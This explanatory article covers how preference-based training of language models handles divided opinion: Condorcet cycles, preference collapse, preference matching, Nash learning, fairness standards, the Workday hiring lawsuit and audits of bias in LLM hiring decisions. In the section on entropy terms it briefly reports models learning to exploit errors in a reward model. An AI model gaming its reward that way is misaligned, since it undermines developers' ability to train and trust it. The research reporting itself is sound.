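The pooled model kept most of its ability to recognise helpful answers, but it preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the tests, nearly seven times as often as the model trained only on judgments of harm. The two halves of the data came from raters given different instructions, not from different social groups. Still, the experiment shows that a model trained on two pooled standards can often violate one of them, even when raters applied that standard in half of the comparisons.

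### Majorities that run in a circle

Sometimes no ranking of the answers matches the majority preference on every pair. Suppose a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This circular pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even when each rater's own ranking is consistent.

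A reward model cannot match these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Standard training gives all three answers the same score, because their Borda counts are equal. The reward model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, when the real split is two to one.

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two answers tie, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities form no cycle. The theorem applies to any way of scoring answers, not just the Bradley-Terry formula, but it does not guarantee that training will find such scores. The 60–40 example has no cycle, and scores that put A above B and B above C would agree with every majority, yet standard training still puts B first.

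#### How likely cycles are

Liu and colleagues go on to prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. In the simplest version of the proof, each rater ranks all the answers and every possible ranking is equally likely. With three raters, any given three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18. If n answers are divided into separate groups of three, each group gives an independent chance of a cycle, so

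P(no cycle) ≤ (17/18)^(n/3)

The chance of a cycle is therefore 5.6% with three answers, at least 44% with 30 and at least 99.7% with 300.

Cycles are less likely when there are few answers, even with many raters. If three answers are ranked at random, the chance of a cycle rises with the number of raters, but only to about 8.8%. Liu and colleagues generated populations with random proportions of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% had a cycle.

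Entirely random rankings also imply that the population has no shared leaning towards any answer. To relax this assumption, Liu and colleagues use the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight that represents its popularity. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. They prove that cycles become almost certain in this model too as the number of answers grows, provided that the number of raters is fixed and the weights stay within fixed limits.

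If the number of answers is fixed instead, adding raters usually makes cycles disappear. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1. In a large population, 60% will prefer A to B, about 67% will prefer B to C, and 75% will prefer A to C, so there is no cycle. Three raters could still produce one by chance, but with 1,000 raters the probability is less than one in a billion. The proof by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. It guarantees a minimum chance of a cycle, but for three answers and m raters that minimum is at most (1/6)^m, which is about 0.5% for three raters and practically zero for 100.

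An open-ended request has a huge number of possible answers, so the case of many answers is realistic. But many of those answers will be about equally popular, and a cycle among them may involve only slim majorities. The three-thirds example is more troubling because each majority is large. That pattern requires organised disagreement, which random rankings from many raters are very unlikely to produce.

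Little is known about how common such cycles are in opinions about language models' answers. Liu and colleagues cite a cycle found in a large electorate, but cycles are rare in real elections with few candidates and many voters. They also acknowledge that raters typically rank only a few answers. Training datasets rarely allow a direct check. In both PRISM and the Anthropic dataset, only one person judged the answers to each request, so there are no majorities to compare. For now, cycles are better evidence of a limit on what reward models can represent than of a common practical problem.

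### How much benefit comparisons can hide

The college example assumed that people always choose the answer that benefits them more. Real choices are less reliable, and this helps to reveal how strongly people feel. Someone with little at stake chooses almost at random, while someone with a lot at stake rarely chooses the worse answer. Gölz and colleagues build this into their analysis. They assume that each user's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that

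P(a user prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (benefit of a − benefit of b)))

Here s measures how reliably users choose the more beneficial answer. When s is zero, they are equally likely to choose either answer, and when s is very large, they almost never choose the worse one. If a user would choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6.

The value of s changes the result of the college example, even with the same illustrative benefits.

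| Reliability of choices | Well-off users who choose grant information | Poor users who choose it | All users who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 4.6 | 39% | 98% | 51% |
| s = 10 | 27% | almost 100% | 42% |
| No errors | 0% | 100% | 20% |

When s is 4.6, grant information narrowly wins because the well-off users care so little that many choose it anyway. These errors by the majority give the poor students' needs more influence on the result.

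But choices still understate strong needs. The poor students have nine times as much at stake as the well-off students, yet when s is 4.6, their choices are only about four times as far from an even split. A person can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so beyond a certain point greater need has almost no effect on the data.

#### The size of the loss

Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by distortion:

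distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit the trained model delivers

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half of the benefit they could have had. The researchers look for the worst case over all possible populations. If each user supplies one comparison, they prove, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

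This is about 2.34 when s is 4.6, and close to s/2 when s is large.

The proof constructs a population in which pooled comparisons don't show which answer is best on average. In an example with s at 4.6, there is one special answer and many ordinary ones. About 2.3% of users gain 1 from the special answer and nothing from the others. The remaining 97.7% gain 0.01 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The special answer wins 99% of the minority's comparisons with an ordinary answer and just under 49% of the majority's, so it wins 50% overall. Comparisons between two ordinary answers also split evenly. Yet the special answer's average benefit is about 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for an ordinary one.

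If each user makes several comparisons and the developer records who made them, an elaborate enough method might find the special answer. Users who choose it over one ordinary answer will nearly always choose it over another, and this pattern would identify the minority. Pooling the comparisons discards that evidence, and Gölz and colleagues show that reward-model training remains subject to the same lower limit however many comparisons each user makes.

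Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the worst-case distortion of reward-model training is always above the unavoidable level and at most the square of that level. When s is 4.6, it is between 2.34 and about 5.5.

The drift penalty can make the loss much larger, with a worst case that grows exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three answers. Most users love answer C, like A a little and gain nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B and gains nothing from the others. Nearly all comparisons are against C. Hardly anyone chooses A over C, but the minority chooses B over C, which can be enough to give B a higher score than A. If the starting model almost never writes C, the drift penalty prevents training from making C common. The trained model therefore mostly writes B, even though A would benefit users far more on average. Nash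 learning, which uses pairwise votes instead of a reward model, keeps the loss within the lower limit even when drift is restricted.

These figures are worst cases, not estimates of how much benefit users of real models lose. They also assume that choices follow the formula above and that every user's benefit fits on the same scale from 0 to 1. Low distortion would not prove that a model is fair, because a model with a high average benefit can still seriously harm a few people. Gölz and colleagues describe high average benefit as necessary but not sufficient for alignment with a varied population.

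#### Lost intensity without disagreement

Comparisons can hide strength of preference even when all raters agree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a language model that has learned several strategies for answering requests. The model cannot always tell similar requests apart, so it has to choose one strategy for a whole group of them. The paper treats each request as a voter whose preferred strategy is the one that works best for it.

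These figures fit an example in the paper:

| Strategy | Benefit on request 1 | Benefit on request 2 | Benefit on request 3 | Total benefit | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C is nearly as good as the best strategy on every request and has the highest total, but it never comes first. Strategy A wins the Borda count despite failing completely on the third request. Zhao and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons and no errors, the best achievable result can exceed the result of training by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

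Recruiting more varied raters would not solve this problem, because their comparisons would still not show how much better one answer is than another. Numerical ratings can show this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to accurate ratings of benefit learns the average benefit of each answer. The experiments by Ali and colleagues also suggested that degrees of opinion are worth collecting. However, one person's four may be another's five, and raters who want more influence can exaggerate.

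### Preferences that raters have no chance to express

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer is secular, a rater who wants a religious one can only pick the best of those, and the reward model learns nothing about that preference. This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta that introduced the Community Alignment dataset.

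The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They prepared 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from one of Meta's Llama models. Of the other three, usually two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The values were the ones that Saakyan and colleagues used to group countries: traditional or secular, and survival or self-expression.

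In every country, people's choices varied widely, though the average was close to balanced. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, and their range matched only 41% of people's preferences.

That figure may overstate how many people want something different from what models usually write. In the main analysis, the researchers excluded cases where participants chose the ordinary Llama answer. They had also selected the requests and answers to bring out differences in values. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. All 21 models predate the current generation.

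The findings about sets of answers matter more for training. Developers usually get the answers for a comparison by having a model respond to the same request several times. The researchers checked how often a set of four such answers included at least one expressing a given value. They then asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values.

| How the model produced four answers | Sets with a traditional answer | Sets with a survival-oriented answer |
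|---|---|---|
| Separately | 15% | 30% |
| Together, with a request for diverse values | 60% | 53% |

The models could therefore express these values in their answers but rarely did so unless asked. Making their word choice more random did not reliably help, because differently worded answers can express the same values.

To test whether the lack of variety affects training, the researchers returned to the requests in PRISM. For each pair of answers, a judge based on GPT-4o chose the one closer to a particular value, such as traditional values. The researchers then trained models on these choices, and the same judge compared the trained models with the original models. Models trained on choices among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, won only about half of the comparisons, roughly what chance would produce. Models trained on choices among answers that a single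 model had written together for variety won around 70% to 90%.

One judge made all the choices in this experiment, so pooling different raters' preferences could not have caused the training to fail. It failed because the answers were too similar. The judge agreed with human labels in 86% of cases on traditional and secular values and 78% on survival and self-expression. Its errors affected every version of the experiment, so they are unlikely to explain the large difference between versions.

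The researchers used the same approach to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds are in languages other than English. The dataset records who made each comparison. The median participant made 67, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can measure how opinion divides on a single request and look for cycles.

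Offering more varied answers can change which preferences pooling overrides, but it does not remove the effects of pooling. In the 60–40 example, A wins if raters compare only A and B. If a developer adds C for variety and shows all three answers equally often, B wins, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

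## From a narrow majority to a single answer

The last step of training may eliminate the minority's answer even when the reward model captures a division of opinion exactly. Suppose 51% of raters prefer coffee to tea. The reward model reproduces this split by scoring coffee 0.04 higher than tea. Xiao and colleagues use the same 51–49 split to show how a model can end up giving only the majority's answer.

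### Maximising reward alone

If training aimed only at the highest average reward, the model would always suggest coffee, because each suggestion of tea earns 0.04 less and nothing else in the objective makes up for the loss. The best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, whether the majority is 51–49 or 99–1. Xiao and colleagues call this result almost trivial, because an average is highest when all the weight is on the highest value. But it means that the reward alone never favors giving the minority's answer. In standard training, the only incentive to give that answer is the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

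### What the penalty changes

Let q be the starting model's probability of suggesting coffee, p the trained model's probability, and g the gap between the two scores. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

p × g − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

A small increase in p gains g in reward for each unit of probability and costs β × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] in penalty. At the best value of p, the gain equals the cost, so

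p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(g/β)

The same reasoning works for any number of answers:

probability of an answer ∝ its starting probability × e^(r/β)

In the drinks example, e^g is 51/49, so training multiplies the starting odds by (51/49)^(1/β). The exponent is 10 when β is 0.1 and 100 when β is 0.01. The table shows how often the trained model suggests coffee.

| Starting model's share for coffee | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
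|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 81% | 86% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 21% | 27% | 93% |

In the first row, where the starting model is even, β = 1 reproduces the raters' split, but lower values exaggerate it, turning a two-point lead into near-unanimity. Larger majorities become near-unanimous with a smaller reduction in β, so that a 60–40 split becomes 98–2 at β = 0.1.

The first column shows a different distortion, which comes from the starting model. If that model suggested coffee 80% of the time before anyone gave feedback, the trained model suggests it 81% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. In the last row, the starting model favours tea, and the trained model suggests tea 79% of the time, although the majority prefers coffee. Lowering β reduces the starting model's bias only by exaggerating the majority's preference. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the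 Kullback-Leibler penalty with others of the same family does not remove the bias either.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at β = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%, which is almost complete preference collapse.

Two cautions apply to such figures. First, only the ratio of r to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) point out in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that developers usually rescale the reward model's scores before using them. A published β alone therefore doesn't show how sharply a model exaggerates majorities. Second, the formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion on a model flexible enough to produce any mix of answers,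 but developers can stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI has done so. They accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but it cannot remove a bias in the target itself.

Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty "merely opposes". The formula supports both descriptions. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and encourages it to spread its answers, and a single number, β, controls both effects. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from feedback therefore also weakens the only term that favours variety.

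### How lopsided starting models are

The starting model's lean matters more the further it is from even. Xiao and colleagues measured this lean in two small open models from Meta, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. They generated two answers to each request and compared the probabilities the starting model gave them. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, with close to 100% of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's predictions for the same pairs were much more spread out.

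If a model starts out giving an answer 99% of the time and β = 1, it would still give that answer 98% of the time after training, even if only 30% of people prefer it. The model would again give the same answer nearly every time, but this time it would be the one the minority prefers.

Xiao and colleagues are unsure why the probabilities are so uneven, but they suspect the length of the answers. A model writes one piece of a word at a time, and the probabilities of the pieces are multiplied to give the probability of the whole answer, so any particular long answer is very improbable. This explanation limits what the experiment can show about opinions. One long defence of tea may be far less probable than one short defence of coffee, but there are many more ways to write a long answer. The starting model could therefore give one text 99 times the probability of another and still defend each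 drink about equally often.

### Preference matching

Preference matching means training a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. To achieve this, Xiao and colleagues drop the comparison with the starting model and use a different objective:

maximise: average of [r(answer) − ln(probability of the answer)]

The average of the second part, including its minus sign, is the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its answers. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer. With two possible answers, entropy is highest, at about 0.69, when the model gives each one half the time.

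In the drinks example, moving from 51% coffee to 100% coffee would raise the average reward by only 0.02 and lose nearly all of the 0.69 in entropy. The best balance is where a small increase in p gains as much reward as it loses in entropy, which happens when g = ln(p/(1 − p)). Since g is the logarithm of 51/49, p is exactly 51%. Xiao and colleagues prove that this entropy term is the only one of its kind that works for every set of scores, apart from additions that don't change the best solution. Its weight must also be exactly 1, because a smaller weight would exaggerate majorities and a larger one would shrink them.

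They want this property only for requests that have no single correct answer. Even for these requests, when there are more than two answers, matching can give a view more influence because it has more wordings, not more supporters. Suppose the model can recommend coffee in two wordings that people like equally, and 51% prefer either one to tea. Matching gives the three answers weights of 51, 51 and 49, so the model recommends coffee 68% of the time.

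#### The experiments

The plain version of the method failed on OPT-1.3B, which stopped producing readable text. Perplexity, a standard measure of how unnatural text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. This probably happened because an entropy term rewards a model for spreading its probability over all possible strings of words, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the term only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability, and kept a penalty for drift on the rest.

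They measured success by generating pairs of answers and calculating how far the trained model's relative probabilities were from the reward model's predictions. A distance of zero would be a perfect match. The table gives the best result for preference matching at the highest and lowest values of β they tried.

| Model | β | Standard training | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
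| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The headline results are the largest improvements for each model, a fall from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama (about 30%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT (about 41%). They come from different values of β, which matters because the researchers divided the reward model's scores by β before using them as the target. At β = 0.1, a 51–49 split becomes a target of 60–40. Xiao and colleagues argue that the rescaled scores may be closer to people's true preferences, but the OPT result does not show that the model matched the proportions the reward model originally learned. At β = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the improvement for OPT was 24%.

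The remaining mismatch was also large. For comparison, a model that always gave an answer with 21% support would have a divergence of 1.57. Preference matching is meant to spread a model's answers, but the Llama model trained with it had lower entropy than the one with standard training (0.79 against 1.05). Xiao and colleagues suggest that it had concentrated on answers above the probability threshold. Its answers were also more than twice as long. The experiments therefore show that preference matching brought two small models from 2022 and 2023 closer to a reward model, but not that a minority's views appeared more often.

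### Later tests

Slocum and colleagues made a less radical change by splitting the standard penalty into its two parts and giving each its own weight. A developer can then raise the weight on entropy to get more varied answers without weakening the part that keeps the model close to the starting model. If the starting model gives every answer equal probability, an entropy weight of 1 produces answers in proportion to people's preferences, as in preference matching.

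They tested the idea on Mistral-7B, another small open model, using direct preference optimisation. The standard version, when asked twice for a very short story about a doctor and a relative, wrote about a Dr Amelia and her father both times. The version with more weight on entropy gave the doctors different names and made the relatives a mother and a sister. Putting more weight on entropy made answers more varied with less loss of quality than making the model's choice of words more random. Variety also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had 128 attempts, though the standard version did better on easy and medium ones.

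The method worked best somewhere between standard training and full proportionality. For the doctor stories, the best entropy weight was twice the standard value. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equal probability, that setting still turns an 80–20 split into 99.9–0.1, which nearly eliminates the minority answer. Slocum and colleagues give a reason to stop short of full proportionality. If some disagreement is careless error, giving extra weight to the majority filters it out. A developer who preserves real minority views will therefore also keep some of these errors.

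Entropy terms were hard to use in other tests. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to write summaries, with an entropy term in place of the usual penalty. Training often became unstable, and the models learned to exploit errors in the reward model. At the middle size, no version with the entropy term beat the starting model, while standard training worked. The smallest model improved at a low learning rate, but it improved about as much without the entropy term. The researchers ran each setting only once, and they measured the quality of summaries, not proportions of opinion. Their method also did nothing to keep the models close to their starting versions, whereas the successful version by Xiao and colleagues did this for improbable answers.

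*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports a similar difficulty on questions where people reasonably disagree. In a pilot, a model trained with an entropy term lost its variety after about 70 training steps, so the researchers switched to rewarding diversity directly. The problem remains open, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests that the loss of entropy may be one of the central challenges in scaling up later-stage training. The mathematics of preference matching is sound, but none of these tests shows it working on a model as large as those companies now deploy.

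### Nash learning

Nash learning, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, takes a different approach. Instead of scoring answers one at a time, the developer trains a model to estimate what share of people would prefer one answer to another. Two language models then compete, each trying to write the answer that more people prefer:

max over the model, min over its rival: P(people prefer the model's answer to the rival's)

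The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Since the rules are the same for both sides, each wins half the time.

Unlike a reward model, this method can represent Condorcet cycles. In the three-thirds example, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. A model that always gave A would lose to a rival that always gave C, which two-thirds of people prefer to A.

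Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two answers tie and the penalties for drift are negligible, the model mixes its answers if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. If A beats every other answer, a rival that always gives A wins more than half of its contests against any model that sometimes gives something else, so the only safe strategy is to give A every time. If every answer loses to some other answer, a rival can beat any model that always gives the same one, so the model has to mix.

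Nash learning can settle on a single answer even when some answers form a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% support, so Nash learning gives the fourth answer every time. It also settles on a single answer whenever the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's preferences correctly, because the answer with the highest score is then a Condorcet winner. In the earlier 60–40 example, standard training would settle on B and Nash learning would settle on A.

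#### How much mixing helps a minority

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning will usually produce a mix of answers rather than a single one, because a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of possible answers grows. With three raters whose rankings follow the Luce model, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. Like their result on cycles, this result assumes that the number of raters stays fixed. With many raters and few answers, there is usually a winner.

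Mixing also does not guarantee that the minority's answer appears. Suppose 70% of people rank A, B and C above D, and 30% put D first. Within both groups, opinion on A, B and C splits into the three-thirds cycle. A model trained with Nash learning gives each of A, B and C a third of the time and never gives D. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, the model draws only on the top set of answers, each of which beats every answer outside the set.

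Even within that set, the model doesn't always give better-supported answers more often. If A beats B by 60–40, B beats C by 70–30 and C beats A by 55–45, the model gives A 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%. B has the largest single victory but appears least often, because each answer's share depends on the margin between the other two.

### When there are only two options

Many decisions have just two options: hire or reject, lend or refuse, help with a request or decline it. Two options cannot form a cycle. Unless opinion divides exactly evenly, one of them has a majority and is the Condorcet winner, so the theorem that guarantees mixed answers does not apply, and a model trained by Nash learning chooses the majority option every time. If 51% of raters would reject an applicant with a gap in employment and 49% would hire them, the model rejects every such applicant.

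Adding a third option may not help. Suppose the choices are reject, hold a second interview, and hire, and each rater likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. By a standard result in voting theory, the middle rater's favourite then beats both alternatives, so there is again a winner. Nash learning is therefore more likely to preserve variety in open-ended writing than in the hiring and lending decisions that make the argument for diverse preferences seem urgent.

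Preference matching would instead reject 51% of these applicants and hire 49%. The minority would have influence in proportion to its size, but chance would decide between identical applicants, which raises a separate fairness problem.

#### Can a different game match proportions?

Nash learning uses the share of people who prefer one answer to another as the payoff in its game. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether a different payoff would make the model give answers in proportions that exactly match people's preferences. They considered payoffs that depend smoothly on the preference between two answers, with the same rule for every pair and any number of answers. They proved that no such rule makes those proportions the game's only solution in every case.

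A method that always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists cannot also give the losing side its proportional share. Developers have to decide which of these goals they want before they choose a payoff.

The impossibility result has an exception that matters for decisions. Shi and colleagues show that matching becomes possible if the payoff can depend on the number of answers. That number is unknown and enormous for open-ended text, but for hire or reject it is two. With a 51–49 split in favour of rejection, these payoffs work:

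| Model's choice | Rival rejects | Rival hires |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 1 | −49/51 |
| Hire | −51/49 | 1 |

A model that rejects 51% of the time gets an average payoff of zero whatever the rival does, and any other proportion lets the rival push the payoff below zero. So a developer could build proportional decisions into a two-option game. Ordinary Nash learning doesn't do this, and neither theorem gives a reason to think it should.

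The result also does not apply to Xiao and colleagues' method, because it adds entropy to a reward instead of setting up a game between pairs of answers.

### One-sided answers in deployed models

The formulas predict collapse under stated conditions, but only measurements can show whether the models people use give one-sided answers to contested questions, and there are few recent measurements. Researchers still cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models often assigned more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion. The Community Alignment study found a narrow range of values, but that finding concerned everyday requests. Both studies tested models older than the current generation.

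There is some evidence of uniformity in style. Slocum and colleagues cite Kobak and colleagues (2024), who found that words ChatGPT favours became far more common in academic papers after its release. But a preference for certain words does not show that a model suppresses opinions.

A model that gives everyone the same answer can still give a balanced one. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that always recommended a higher minimum wage would leave out the views of the other 45%. If it instead always gave the same balanced summary of all four proposals, it would still have collapsed to a single answer, but that answer would include every respondent's choice. If most raters prefer balanced answers to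 contested questions, preference collapse could make a model more balanced.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests two measures that capture this difference. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that appear in the model's answers, and validity is the share of views in the answers that people actually hold. In the inequality example, an answer that presented the minimum wage, education and a proposal with no supporters would have a coverage of 50% and a validity of 67%. Coverage counts a view held by 10% of people as much as one held by 55%, so it doesn't measure whether views appear in proportion to their support. The scores also depend on who drew up the list of views and who judged which of them were defensible. If the list left out a minority's position, a model could omit it too and still achieve full coverage.

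## Equal say and equal treatment

The fourth premise of the argument is that overriding a group's preferences is unfair. "Unfair" here can mean a lack of equal say or a lack of equal treatment. Equal say is fairness in how much each group's preferences influence the model, and members of a group may object that they had too little influence. Equal treatment is fairness in how the model's decisions treat the people they are about. An applicant, a borrower or a defendant may object that the model treated them more harshly than someone else with the same merits.

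### What each standard requires

Equal say can mean equal influence on the training data or equal influence on the finished model. Pooling gives raters a kind of equal influence on the data, because it counts every comparison once. In the parking-permit example, every vote counted equally, yet the trained model almost never gave the answer the pensioners preferred. Calling that unequal means judging the finished model, for instance by how often it agrees with each group's choices.

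In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) treat equal say as a matter of procedural fairness. They require that training preserve distinct preferences and that its objective not systematically disadvantage any group. Procedural fairness usually concerns how people reach a decision rather than what they decide. Job applicants also care about procedural fairness, but in the hiring process rather than in the model's training. They want the same criteria for everyone, a chance to correct mistakes and reasons for a rejection. Training the model fairly doesn't guarantee any of these.

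US employment law recognises two ways of violating equal treatment. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), a study of résumé screening, describes how a disparate-impact claim proceeds under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The applicants first show a disparity in outcomes. A common test is the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The employer can then defend the disparity by showing that it comes from job-related criteria that the business needs.

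A model can satisfy equal say and still fail this test. Suppose a developer trains a screening model on comparisons from equal numbers of men and women. Most raters of both sexes prefer assessments that count a career break against an applicant, so the model rejects everyone who has had one and advances half of the rest. Neither sex outvoted the other, but if 30% of the female applicants and 5% of the male applicants have had a break, the model advances 35% of the women and 47.5% of the men, which makes the women's rate only 74% of the men's. Unless career breaks help predict ability to do the job, the employer has no good defence.

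Equal treatment can also exist without equal say. Suppose a hospital asks three senior nurses to write the principles for its screening model, and they consult nobody. Their principles allow the model to consider only licences, clinical skills and relevant experience, and the model applies them accurately. Almost nobody affected had any influence on the model, yet applicants with the same qualifications get the same result.

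Anti-discrimination law protects equal treatment. An applicant who sues does not have to prove anything about who trained the model, and an employer cannot defeat the claim merely by showing that the raters were diverse.

### The Workday lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit over automated hiring relies on disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), relaying reporting by Reuters, explains in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

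In May 2025, the judge, Rita Lin, gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Her order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) identifies the critical issue as whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on applicants over forty. In June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law. She let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The following month she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim, according to Law360's running case record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

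More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring nationwide class actions as well. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the group bringing the age claim. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The company argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

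That comparison is weak evidence in either direction. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore be rejected or hear nothing whether or not AI had scored them. Detecting a disparate impact requires comparing success rates between groups, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages.

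Even a victory for the plaintiffs would not show that unequal say causes unequal treatment. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past discrimination. Workday disputes this. The alleged bias comes from records of past hiring, not from overriding some raters' preferences. Some of the screening may not depend on training. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the court has allowed claims over what Workday's own AI does, but not over screening on criteria that an employer chose.

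### Identical applications with different names

Researchers can test equal treatment without a company's records by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Economists first did this with human employers. In a 2004 American experiment, applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than the same applications with distinctively Black names. A larger experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies, published in 2022, found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

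In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the second experiment to language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applications for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen, considering one applicant at a time. A second set of pairs compared male and female names.

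The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave a yes answer for White-coded names 2.12 points more often than for Black-coded names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap. Positive numbers in the table mean that the model favoured White-coded or male names.

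| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are small enough to be chance, as is Gemini's gender gap.

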